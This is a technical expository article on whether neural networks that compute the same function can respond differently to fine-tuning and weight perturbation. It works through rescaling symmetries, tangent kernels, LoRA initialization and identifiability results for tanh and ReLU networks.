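# Whether a neural network's response to fine-tuning and perturbation depends on its function or on its weights

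## What would it mean for a response to training to be a property of the function?

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts the many numbers in the formula, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Their outputs may still diverge if both are trained on the same new examples, or if random noise of the same size is added to the weights of each. The question is whether that later behaviour depends on the function a network computes or on the particular weights that compute it.

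### Weights, functions and responses

A tiny network is enough to fix the terms. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = u₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + u₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight w, a bias b and an outgoing weight u. Biases count as weights here, so this architecture (the layout of units and connections) has six weights, and θ is the list of all six.

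The realization map, written ρ, sends a weight setting θ to the function the network computes. The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings of one architecture that compute it on every input. Fibres can be large, and their size varies. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) works through a close relative of the tiny network, with an extra bias and a final ReLU on the output, making seven weights in all. For one choice of signs, the function is flat, then bends, rises, bends again and rises at a new slope. Five numbers describe it: two bend points, two slopes and a height. With seven weights and five numbers, the fibre has two dimensions, one for rescaling each hidden unit. Multiplying a unit's incoming weight and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged.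 For another choice of signs, the final ReLU removes everything the first hidden unit contributes, so two numbers fix the function and the fibre has five dimensions.

Training needs a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. Gradient descent, in the form that Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give it, repeats the step

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

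where ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight grows, and η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define it, is training a pre-trained model with a new loss or on a new data set. Weight perturbation is cruder: replace θ with θ + ε, where ε is a small disturbance, often random, and look at the outputs again. A network's response is the change in its outputs after a stated update or a stated disturbance.

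Fine-tuning and perturbation both act on the weights, and the function changes only as a result. If an update takes the weight setting θ to U(θ), the response is the change in the function, ρ(U(θ)) − ρ(θ). The function determines this response if any two settings of one architecture with the same ρ(θ) have the same response, that is, if the response is constant along each fibre of ρ. The definition is restricted to one architecture, since a difference in response could otherwise come from the layout rather than the weights.

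Zhao and colleagues point out in their survey that two settings related by a symmetry have the same loss but may have different gradients, so training from them can go differently. But swapping the two hidden units of the tiny network also swaps the entries of the gradient, so after the step one network is still a reordered copy of the other and computes the same function. Different gradients therefore count as a different response only if the outputs after the step also differ.

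### On which inputs do the networks agree?

Whether two networks are functionally equivalent depends on which inputs are considered. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) defines two networks as equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs are the same for every input in the set. Suppose the tiny network has a single training example, at x = 1, and that the data distribution (the source of all data, both training and unseen) yields only positive x. Four settings of the weights then give the following results.

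| Network | Function | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at −1 | Agrees with A on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) | 2 | 4 | 0 | – |
| B | 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | 5 | 0 | the training data |
| C | 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 4 | 1 | the data distribution |
| D | ½ ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x) | 2 | 4 | 0 | every input |

Networks with different weights that agree on the training data are easy to construct. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for two-layer networks with more hidden units, H, than training inputs, k. The incoming and outgoing weights of all but k hidden units can be changed at will, and solving a linear system then gives outgoing weights for the remaining k units that restore the original outputs on the training inputs. Outputs at other inputs may change. A unique solution exists whenever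 the k units' activations on the training inputs form an invertible matrix. With n input coordinates and m outputs, this leaves (H − k)(m + n) directions in which the weights can move freely. A network with 1,000 hidden units, 100 training inputs, ten input coordinates and one output has 9,900 of them. Network B is built from A in the same way, although the theorem is for smooth activations. The second unit receives a bias of −1, which makes its output zero at x = 1, and the first unit's outgoing weight rises from 1 to 2 to compensate.

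Two networks agree on the data distribution if they give equal outputs on every input the distribution can produce. Weaker conditions, such as equal loss, don't guarantee this. The 2025 survey describes a self-supervised linear network whose loss depends only on inner products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs together changes them without changing the loss. The survey also defines a "distribution symmetry", which preserves only an expected value and lets individual outputs change. An equal test score is therefore poor evidence that two networks agree even on the distribution, except in special cases such as a probabilistic model that matches the true distribution exactly.

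Agreement on every input is the strongest condition, and it implies the other two as long as the training data come from the distribution. Network D rescales one unit of A and still agrees with A on every input. If A and B respond differently to fine-tuning, their outputs at x = 2 might be the cause, but outputs can't explain a difference between A and D, because theirs are identical.

### Three kinds of non-identifiability

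Reizinger and colleagues draw related distinctions for autoregressive language models, which assign a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. A property is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. They name three ways a property can fail to be identifiable.

Functional non-identifiability arises when some prompts never occur in a language. For example, if every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, the prompt "abaa" has probability zero. The usual measure of fit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weights each sequence by its probability under the language, so a model's completion of that prompt doesn't affect it. Two models can therefore fit perfectly but complete the prompt differently, like A and C, which agree on the data distribution and disagree elsewhere.

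ε-non-identifiability is an approximate version of the same problem. If every sequence has some positive probability, a perfect fit guarantees agreement everywhere and the first kind of failure disappears. But real models fit only approximately, and a model within a small divergence ε of another may still lack a property that the other has. The paper's example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Reizinger and colleagues start with a distribution that has this ability and change its completions only on sequences shaped like such prompts, which produces a nearby distribution without the ability. These sequences become rarer as the prompts lengthen, so the divergence can be made smaller than any chosen ε. In practice, most matched pairs of large models would probably have this kind of near-agreement on the data distribution.

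Parameter non-identifiability means that different weights can compute the same function on every input. Reizinger and colleagues note that it cannot affect performance before further training but may matter a good deal for fine-tuning. Some of their evidence compares Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) that have different shapes but equal pre-training loss, which is a looser match than their own definition requires. None of the paper's three kinds of non-identifiability covers models that agree only on the training data, because the paper assumes that models have also reached minimal test loss.

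### Where the difference could lie

Suppose two networks match on some set of inputs but respond differently to the same fine-tuning run. The easiest check is to compare their outputs on more inputs. For A and B, one extra query, at x = 2, shows that they differ. If such differences explain the different responses, the explanation depends only on the function.

The function determines the input Jacobian, which is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A slope is the limit of [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h as h shrinks to 0, so it depends only on the outputs at x and at nearby inputs. Anyone who knows the outputs on an open region, meaning a set that contains a small neighbourhood of each of its points, therefore already knows the input Jacobian there wherever it exists. The Jacobian does add information when the output is known only at an isolated training point. For example, A and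 B both give 2 at x = 1, but just to the right of that point A has slope 2 and B has slope 3. Matching input Jacobians is thus a convenient way to match nearby outputs.

The parameter Jacobian, by contrast, can differ between networks that compute the same function. It is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, the limit of [f(x; θ + h) − f(x; θ)]/h, where h is now a small change to one weight. The first term is the output of a network with different weights, and usually a different function, so no number of queries to the present network will supply it. For example, networks A and D agree on every input, but at x = 1 the first hidden unit has activation 1 in A and 2 in D. Raising the outgoing weight u₁ by h therefore raises the output of A by h and that of D by 2h.

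The tangent kernel summarizes the parameter Jacobian as a function of pairs of inputs. Its value K(x,x′) is the inner product of the parameter Jacobians at x and x′, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists of derivatives. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that the kernel governs how the function changes under gradient descent, since it gives the effect at x of a small step on x′. The kernel leaves out some information, such as the order of the hidden units, which can be changed without altering it.

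The last candidate is the weights themselves. Together with the data and the training rule, they determine the response, because one can run the training and observe it. Saying that the response depends on the weights is therefore correct but not very informative, unless the claim specifies which facts about the weights matter.

### Determined by the function, or expressible over inputs

A property is determined by the function if it is the same for any two networks of one architecture that agree on every input. A property is expressible over inputs if one can write it as a function of inputs, even if computing it takes the weights. Any property determined by the function is also expressible over inputs, at least in the loose sense that one could compute it from the table of inputs and outputs. The converse is false, and the standard counterexample is the tangent kernel. The kernel takes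 two inputs and returns a number, so it is expressible over inputs, and one can compare the kernels of two networks without lining up their weights. But networks A and D compute the same function and have different kernels, with K(1,1) equal to 6 for A and 7.5 for D.

Much apparent disagreement about whether fine-tuning behaviour is "functional" comes from using the word in two senses. It can mean that a description over inputs is enough to predict the behaviour, or that the network's function alone is enough. Finding that tangent kernels predict how networks fine-tune shows that the behaviour is functional in the first sense. It can still fail to be functional in the second, because two networks with the same function can have different kernels.

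Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, with random initial weights and the right scaling, the kernel converges to one that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays fixed during training. Two networks that match in these respects have the same kernel, so if they also compute the same function, gradient descent changes that function in the same way. At finite width, the kernel depends on the weights and changes during training.

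### Why complexity measures have a stake in this

A function-space complexity measure is a score computed from the input-output function alone. For a network that answers yes or no to short strings of bits, one such measure is the Lempel–Ziv complexity of its answers to all possible inputs, written in a row. This is low when the row is repetitive enough to compress well. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) develops a related idea for generalization theory and treats all weight settings with the same predictive behaviour as one object. Shen applies functional equivalence to whole classes of networks. A layer of d hidden units has d! orderings, so a region with only 1/d! of the volume of weight space already contains weights for every function in the class, and a bound on the complexity of the class can shrink accordingly. Networks A and D compute the same function, so any function-space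 measure must give them the same score. A good enough measure might predict how easily a network fine-tunes or how well it withstands noise if these responses are constant along fibres. If they vary, two networks with equal scores can respond differently, and refining the measure will not separate them.

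## Can two networks that agree on every input learn differently?

Yes, and a network with one hidden unit and two weights is enough to show it. Let f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), where w is the incoming weight and v is the outgoing weight. The settings (w, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute ReLU(x), so they lie in the same fibre. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 turns the first setting into the second. The first network is balanced, meaning its two weights have equal size, and the second is unbalanced.

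### The same step from two settings

Both networks now get one training example, x = 1 with target 2, and the loss is ½(f(1) − 2)². As long as w is positive, f(1) equals vw, so the gradient is (vw − 2)v for w and (vw − 2)w for v. Both networks start with an output of 1, so vw − 2 is −1, and a gradient descent step of size η replaces w with w + ηv and v with v + ηw.

| | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
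| Weights (w, v) at the start | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after one step of size 0.01 | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output at x = 1 | 1.0201 | 2.0002 |
| Weights after one step of size 0.1 instead | (1.1, 1.1) | (10.01, 1.1) |
| Output at x = 1 | 1.21 | 11.011 |

With step size 0.01, the unbalanced network gets almost exactly to the target in one step, while the balanced one covers 2% of the distance and needs about 130 steps to reach 1.99. With step size 0.1, the balanced network climbs steadily towards 2, but the unbalanced one overshoots to 11 on the first step and falls to about −71 on the second. On the third step, its incoming weight falls to about −49. ReLU then returns zero at x = 1, so the gradient is zero and the output there stays at 0.

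Multiplying out the new weights shows where the difference comes from:

(w + ηv)(v + ηw) = vw + η(w² + v²) + η²vw

The function fixes vw but not the tangent kernel K(1,1) = w² + v², which is 2 in the balanced network and 100.01 in the unbalanced one. Rescaling can make this kernel arbitrarily large, so the function puts no upper limit on how far a single step moves the output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves the same for a product of two weight matrices, as long as the gradient terms don't all vanish. Kim's exact formula for the change in the product also reproduces the 2.0002 in the table.

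The descent lemma accounts for both halves of the table. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) uses this standard result to explain why larger gradients help. A step of size η lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient, provided η is at most 1/L, where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes. The squared length is 2 for the balanced network and 100.01 for the unbalanced one, so the unbalanced one gains more from a small step. But L also rises, from about 1 to about 100 near the starting point, so the guarantee covers steps of up to about 1 for the balanced network and only 0.01 for the unbalanced one.

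*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* already described this effect in 2017, with an example of two rescaled networks that compute very different functions after a single update. It adds that on unbalanced networks, gradient descent can greatly increase the small weights while barely changing the large ones. In the table, a step of 0.01 doubles v and changes w by one part in 10,000. But not every symmetry has this effect. According to *Neural Mechanics* (2020), translation symmetries, where adding a constant to certain weights leaves the outputs unchanged, do not affect gradient descent.

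### Different end points

One could object that the two networks differ only in speed. With very small steps, both products rise from 1 to 2 through the same values, and both networks end up computing 2·ReLU(x). Giving each network its own step size would remove most of the difference.

The objection fails when there are two products to learn. Let f(x) = v₁w₁x₁ + v₂w₂x₂, a network without ReLU whose function depends only on the products p₁ = v₁w₁ and p₂ = v₂w₂. Both products start at 1. The single training example is x = (1, 1) with target 4, so the output starts at 2 and must rise by 2. Any split of that increase between p₁ and p₂ fits the example perfectly.

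Write r = 4 − p₁ − p₂ for the remaining error. With very small steps, training follows the same pair of equations for each pair of weights:

dw/dt = rv and dv/dt = rw

Each product then grows at the rate r(w² + v²). If all four weights start at 1, both products grow at first at the rate 2r and end at (2, 2). If the second pair starts at (10, 0.1), the starting function is the same, but p₂ initially grows about 50 times as fast as p₁ and accounts for nearly all of the increase.

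The exact end point takes a little algebra. Adding the two equations gives d(w + v)/dt = r(w + v), and subtracting them gives d(w − v)/dt = −r(w − v). So by any given moment the sum w + v has grown by some factor g and the difference w − v has shrunk by the same factor. Both pairs share the same g, because they share the same r. Since vw = ¼[(w + v)² − (w − v)²], the products are

p₁ = ¼ · 2²g² = g²

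p₂ = ¼(10.1²g² − 9.9²/g²) = 25.5025g² − 24.5025/g²

Training stops when p₁ + p₂ = 4, which happens at g² ≈ 1.04. The products end near (1.04, 2.96).

| | All weights 1 | Second pair (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Products before training | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Products after training | (2, 2) | (1.04, 2.96) |
| Output at (1, 1), the training input | 4 | 4 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 2 | 1.04 |
| Output at (1, −1) | 0 | −1.92 |

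The two networks agreed on every input before training. After training, they agree on the training input and disagree almost everywhere else. Changing the step size can't remove this disagreement, because where each network ends up doesn't depend on the step size when the steps are very small. The networks end up different because training conserves w₂² − v₂², which stays at 0 in one network and at 99.99 in the other.

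Kim's theorem for matrices has a counterpart to this. An extreme rescaling makes the step follow one of two parts of the gradient, depending on which way the rescaling goes. The two parts generally point in different directions, so rescaling can change the step's direction as well as lengthen it.

### A unit that never starts

A hidden unit with outgoing weight 0 adds nothing to the output on any input, so its incoming weight has no effect on the function. The incoming weight does affect training, however. Suppose a network consists of one such unit, v·ReLU(wx) with v = 0, and is trained on the input x = 1 with target 1. The output is 0, so the error is 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 adds 0.1·ReLU(w) to v and leaves w unchanged, because the update to w is proportional to v.

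If (w, v) = (1, 0), the outgoing weight rises to 0.1 and so does the output. On the next step the incoming weight starts to change too, and training proceeds normally. If (w, v) = (0, 0), neither weight changes on this step or any later one, whatever the data and the step size. In a larger network, the same pair of units would be trainable in one copy but not in the other, although the two copies would give identical outputs before training.

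Rescaling cannot turn one of these settings into the other, since multiplying an incoming weight of 1 by a positive number never gives 0. So settings in the same fibre can differ in ways that affect training and that balancing the weights would not remove.

This problem arises in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method engineers use to fine-tune language models. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix and adds the product BA of two small trainable matrices. BA must be zero at the start for fine-tuning to begin from the pretrained function. If both matrices were zero, as in the (0, 0) case, neither would ever change, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and the gradient for B contains A. The usual choice is B = 0 with a random A, but A = 0 with a random B also preserves the pretrained function.

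Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, compared setting B to zero with setting A to zero, both in theory and in experiments on language models. Setting B to zero gave better performance on average. Their analysis suggests that it allows larger learning rates before the outputs become unstable. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) similarly concludes that, for very wide networks trained with Adam, a popular optimizer, fine-tuning is stable and efficient with B = 0 but not with A = 0. The comparison is close to a direct test of the question, because the two models have the same architecture, compute the same function before fine-tuning and receive the same data.

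### Rescaling larger networks on purpose

If weights with the same function train at different speeds, one can look for weights that train faster. Armenta, Judge and colleagues (2020) did this at random in *Neural Teleportation*, drawing a number τ for each hidden unit and multiplying the weight from unit a to unit b by τ_b/τ_a. In a check on one network, 100 such moves changed the weights by 0.08 on average, compared with a typical weight size of 0.18, and changed the loss by about 10⁻¹⁰, which is rounding error.

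For the main experiment, they drew each τ from the ranges −1.9 to −0.1 and 0.1 to 1.9, and applied the change once, right after initialization. A negative τ turns ReLU into min(0, x), which technically changes the architecture. This is probably harmless, since flipping signs alone gives a network that trains as a mirror image of the original. They trained a fully connected network and three convolutional ones (VGG, ResNet18 and DenseNet) on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without momentum, at learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. They ran each configuration five times for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The paper reports 72 configurations and 720 training curves, but the factors it lists multiply to only 48 and 480.

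The rescaled networks trained faster for every model and data set, but the paper shows this only in plots and doesn't give a number for the speed-up. In a control experiment, moving the weights the same distance in a random direction, without preserving the function, brought no gain, so distance alone doesn't explain the effect. With the Xavier method, a standard way of scaling random starting weights, however, the gain was clear only for VGG.

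Larger gradients are a likely cause. The paper's formula implies that rescaling over this range multiplies the squared gradient of a weight between two hidden layers by about 6.7 on average, which acts much like a larger step size. The curves are averages over three learning rates, including 0.0001, where a larger step would probably help on its own. The experiment shows that networks with the same function can train differently, as in the one-unit example, but not that the rescaled network would still do better if each network had its best learning rate.

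Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, replaced the random draw with a search. At chosen moments in training, their algorithm looks for weights with the same loss and the largest possible gradient, moves there and continues gradient descent. They also proved that if the move makes the gradient larger by a factor of at least [(1 + ηL)/(1 − ηL)]^T, then after T further steps the gradient will still be at least as large as it would have been without the move. Here η is the learning rate and L bounds how fast the length of the gradient can change as the weights move. For ηL = 0.01, the guarantee requires a gradient 22% larger to cover ten steps, and one more than seven times as large to cover a hundred.

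Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a small three-layer regression network, where it sped up both plain gradient descent and AdaGrad, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 80 epochs. Right after the first epoch, the algorithm moved the weights four times, using a different batch of 20 images each time. Training loss then fell faster, but the network overfitted earlier and its validation accuracy was slightly worse. They suggest that regions with large gradients may contain sharp minima that generalize poorly.

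This result is weaker evidence about functions than it seems, because in a nonlinear network the transformation depends on the batch and preserves the outputs only on that batch. The MNIST networks before and after a transformation therefore agree on 20 training inputs, not on every input, and some of the later difference between them could come from differences in their functions.

Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, avoid this problem by using only positive rescalings of ReLU units. The function of such a network depends on products of weights along paths from input to output, like vw in the one-unit example. Rescaling doesn't change these products, but it changes how gradient descent moves them. Their method picks the rescaling that makes a step on the weights most closely resemble a step taken directly on the products. It needs no data, and they apply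 it once, at initialization.

On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks rescaled in this way reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs. A convolutional network reached a best test accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% without rescaling. Another method, which rescales at every iteration to shrink the weights, did not speed up training of the fully connected networks, so the choice of rescaling matters. The gains shrank as the learning rate rose, which again suggests that much of the benefit is faster training that a larger learning rate could also provide.

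All these networks were trained from scratch, so the differences were in how a random starting function responded to training. For pre-trained language models, Reizinger and colleagues point to an experiment by Liu and others, who embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its function. After fine-tuning, the embedded model's downstream accuracy differed by 10% from that of another model, but the two had matched only in pre-training loss, not in function.

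Kim's experiments hold the function fixed in trained Transformers. An attention head, the part of a Transformer that decides which tokens to draw on, uses its query and key weights only through their product, so multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c leaves the head's output unchanged. A similar rescaling works for the value and output weights. Kim rescaled heads this way in 66 tests on publicly available text classifiers, and no predicted label changed. But the first-order change that one gradient step makes to the product of the paired weights grew by a factor of between 10 and 23. Those figures are for a single step, not a whole fine-tuning run.

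The rescalings were also stronger than those that occur by accident. Balancing the paired weights in the public models that Kim examined requires factors between 0.837 and 1.077. By Kim's formula, a factor of 0.837 multiplies one part of the first-order step by 0.70 and the other by 1.43, a noticeable change but much smaller than tenfold. Deliberate processing could produce larger imbalances. Kim points out that some compression methods first rescale adjacent layers without changing the function, so a model prepared for compression and its original could give identical answers but respond differently to the same fine-tuning step.

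## How much do the weights hold that the full function does not?

The pairs of networks in the previous section computed the same function but learned differently, because one was a rescaled copy of the other or because a hidden unit was silent. Whether such pairs are typical depends on how large fibres are. If the function nearly determines the weights, it also determines almost everything that depends on them, including how the network responds to training. Mathematicians have studied this question, called identifiability, since the early 1990s, and the answer depends heavily on the activation function.

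### Tanh networks

Take one hidden layer with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation that runs from −1 to 1:

f(x) = c + u₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + uₙ tanh(wₙx + bₙ)

Reordering the units leaves f unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of a unit's w, b and u together, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Sussmann (1992) proved that there are no other such changes if the network is irreducible, meaning that no unit has a zero outgoing or a zero incoming weight, and no two units have the same w and b, or exact negatives of each other's. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which two irreducible networks with the same function must also have the same number of hidden units. With n units the fibre therefore has n!·2ⁿ members, which is 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten. These members are isolated points, so the weights cannot vary continuously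 without changing f.

Allowing x to be complex shows why this is true. tanh(z) blows up at z = iπ(k + ½) for every integer k, so a unit blows up at x = (−b + iπ(k + ½))/w. These points lie on a vertical line with real part −b/w and are spaced π/|w| apart, and the strength of each blow-up is u/w. So f determines |w|, and choosing a sign for w then determines b and u. If several units share a line, the point nearest the real axis belongs to the unit with the largest |w|, and one can subtract that unit and repeat the process.

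Fefferman (1994) used the same idea for networks of any depth. The input to a second-layer unit blows up at the first layer's singular points, so the second-layer unit's singular points accumulate around them, and this accumulation shows which layer a unit belongs to. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) credits this as the first identification result for multi-layer networks. Fefferman's theorem requires a list of conditions on the weights and biases, which he distilled from his method of proof, according to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019). Vlačić and Bölcskei then resolved the tanh case much more generally. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), they showed that the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) generates all the redundancy in tanh networks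 of any architecture. The slogan "For neural networks, function determines form" is the title of a 1993 paper by Albertini and Sontag, which Grigsby and colleagues describe as covering activations slightly more general than tanh.

### Reordering and sign flips do not affect training

The remaining symmetries would matter if training treated the members of the fibre differently. It doesn't. Any combination of reorderings and sign flips multiplies the list of weights θ by a matrix P with a single 1 or −1 in each row and column. The loss depends only on the outputs, so L(Pθ) = L(θ), and differentiating both sides gives ∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ). A gradient step from Pθ therefore lands at

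Pθ − ηP∇L(θ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

After the step, the flipped and reordered network is still a flipped and reordered copy of the original, and it computes the same function. The same holds after every later step of the run.

Momentum adds up past gradients, so P multiplies that sum as well. Adam divides a running average of each gradient entry by the square root of a running average of its square. Reordering moves both averages together, and a sign flip changes only the first, so the update is again multiplied by P. If random noise ε is isotropic, meaning it has the same distribution in every direction, then Pε has the same distribution as ε. The two networks may react differently to a particular draw, but their outputs degrade equally on average over draws.

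For an irreducible tanh network, the function determines the response to all four. No reducible setting of the same architecture computes the same function, since removing its redundant units would give an irreducible network with fewer units. A network is reducible only if some of its weights satisfy an exact equation, so a one-layer tanh network with randomly drawn weights is irreducible with probability one. The argument assumes that the optimizer starts afresh. If Adam keeps its running averages from earlier training, the response to fine-tuning also depends on those averages, which the function doesn't determine.

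### ReLU networks

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, a unit with input weight w, bias b and output weight u puts a kink at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by u|w|. One can recover −b/w and u|w| from the function, but not u and w separately.

With more inputs and layers, each unit has a boundary that separates the inputs where it is active from those where it is not. For two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer unit is a straight line. The boundary of a second-layer unit bends wherever it crosses one of these lines, because the first-layer unit switches on or off there, which changes the slope of what the second-layer unit receives. So where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this to reconstruct a network layer by layer. Their method works only if the boundaries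 of every pair of units in adjacent layers cross and the kinks remain visible in the output.

Several later theorems address which architectures have identifiable weights. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, studied networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved the most general result so far in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. They also point out that the earlier theorems rule out fewer competing weight settings than readers might think.

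| Result | Architectures | Other weight settings it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Kording | any, if the weights meet the crossing and visibility conditions | those that meet the same conditions |
| Phuong and Lampert | widths of at least 2 that never increase | generic ones |
| Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick | hidden layers at least as wide as the input | those that meet Rolnick and Kording's conditions |
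| Grillo and Montúfar | input and all hidden layers of width at least 2 | all |

Here "generic" means free of certain exact coincidences, such as three boundaries meeting where only two should. The last column matters because a fibre can include settings that are not well behaved. Grillo and Montúfar solved this problem by first showing that all generic settings with the same function have the same pattern of visible kinks, so if one meets the crossing and visibility conditions, the others do too. They then showed that the non-generic settings compute only a lower-dimensional family of functions, so an open set of weights can have functions outside that family.

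An open set has positive volume but need not fill most of the weight space. The identifiable and non-identifiable settings each contain open sets, and Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an unsolved problem.

Their theorem also gives the maximum functional dimension of a network. The functional dimension of a weight setting is the number of independent ways the function can change when the weights move very slightly. Formally, it is the largest rank of the parameter Jacobian over all finite sets of inputs. For every architecture the theorem covers, the maximum is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 11,301 weights, so its functional dimension can reach 11,101. At that maximum, the function leaves 200 of the weights' degrees of freedom undetermined, less than 2% of the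 total.

Those 200 numbers are the scales of the hidden units, and unlike sign flips, they affect training. Rescaling multiplies the weights by a diagonal matrix D with positive entries. This multiplies the gradient by the inverse, ∇L(Dθ) = D⁻¹∇L(θ), so a gradient step from Dθ ends at Dθ − ηD⁻¹∇L(θ). Taking the step from θ first and then rescaling gives Dθ − ηD∇L(θ). The two results differ unless D leaves every weight with a nonzero gradient unchanged. For an identifiable ReLU network, then, the function and one positive number per hidden unit together determine the response, but the balanced and unbalanced networks showed that the function alone does not.

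Without the restriction on width, subtracting the number of hidden units from the number of weights can overstate the functional dimension. Grigsby and colleagues studied chains with one input and one unit per layer. However long such a chain is, its function is flat, then sloped, then flat again, or a simpler version of this, so four numbers are enough to describe it. A chain of ten layers has 20 weights and nine hidden units, so the subtraction gives 11, but the functional dimension is 4.

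### When the function leaves more open

The result for tanh does not hold when a network has duplicate units. Suppose two tanh units have the same incoming weight and bias, and outgoing weights a and s − a. The function depends on the outgoing weights only through their sum, s. If the outgoing weights are equal, the two units receive the same gradient and remain copies of each other throughout training, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. If they are 10 and −9, the incoming weights get different gradients and the units become different on the first step. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) is about networks with redundant units like these.

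In ReLU networks there is also an ambiguity about which side of its boundary a unit is active on. Grillo and Montúfar point to an example in Ramakrishnan's *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), which shows that the last hidden layer can remain ambiguous even if the crossing and visibility conditions hold. A case with one input and two units shows the mechanism:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1

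The two sides are equal for every x. But between 0 and 1 both units on the left are active and both on the right are inactive, so no rescaling or reordering of units turns one side into the other. Suppose both networks take one gradient step on x = ½ with target 2, squared-error loss ½(f(x) − 2)² and a step size of 0.1. On the left, the output at ½ rises from 1 to 1.41, and the output at 5 rises from 5 to 5.72. On the right, the step changes only the output bias, so the output rises by exactly 0.1 at every input. Such cases require an exact cancellation (here the two slopes add up to zero), so random weights almost never produce them.

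Other exceptions don't require a coincidence. Grillo and Montúfar prove that, on an open set of weights, a network can be minimal without being identifiable, where minimal means that no network with fewer units in the same layers computes its function. Their result covers networks with at least two hidden layers, at least four units in the last of them and at least two units in every other layer, including the output. In their construction, two units of the last hidden layer are active on every input they can receive, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged. Together they compute a linear map, the product VW of their outgoing and incoming weights. Replacing V with VM⁻¹ and W with MW gives the same product for any invertible 2 × 2 matrix M close to the identity. M has four entries, and rescaling the two units accounts for two of them, so the fibre has two more dimensions than rescaling alone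 would give it. Both units are needed, because a single unit can't produce a map of rank two.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick list further mechanisms. In one, two units in adjacent layers are never active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect on the function. When the earlier unit is inactive, it outputs zero, and when it is active, the later unit outputs zero. For the same reason, the weight has no effect on any derivative of the outputs, so a sufficiently small gradient step has the same effect on two networks that differ only in this weight. The weight can affect the function only once training has moved the boundaries enough for both units to be active on the same input.

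Functional dimension can even vary within one fibre. Grigsby and colleagues give two settings of the same seven weights that both compute ReLU(x + 1):

ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1)

ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 2))

In the upper network, one hidden unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, and their slopes happen to match. A slight change to the weights makes the slopes differ and adds a kink near 0, and the functional dimension is at least 4. In the lower network, the final ReLU removes the second hidden unit's contribution. Wherever the output is differentiable in the weights, small changes can only change the slope and move the kink, and the functional dimension is 2. Weight noise can therefore change the two networks' functions in different ways, and no choice of scales can remove this difference.

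Researchers have estimated how often random weights have such extra freedom, but only for small networks. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick took several architectures with hidden layers as wide as the input, drew 5,000 random initializations for each architecture, and estimated the functional dimension at each initialization. The share of initializations that reached the maximum was as follows:

| | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
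|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| Depth 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

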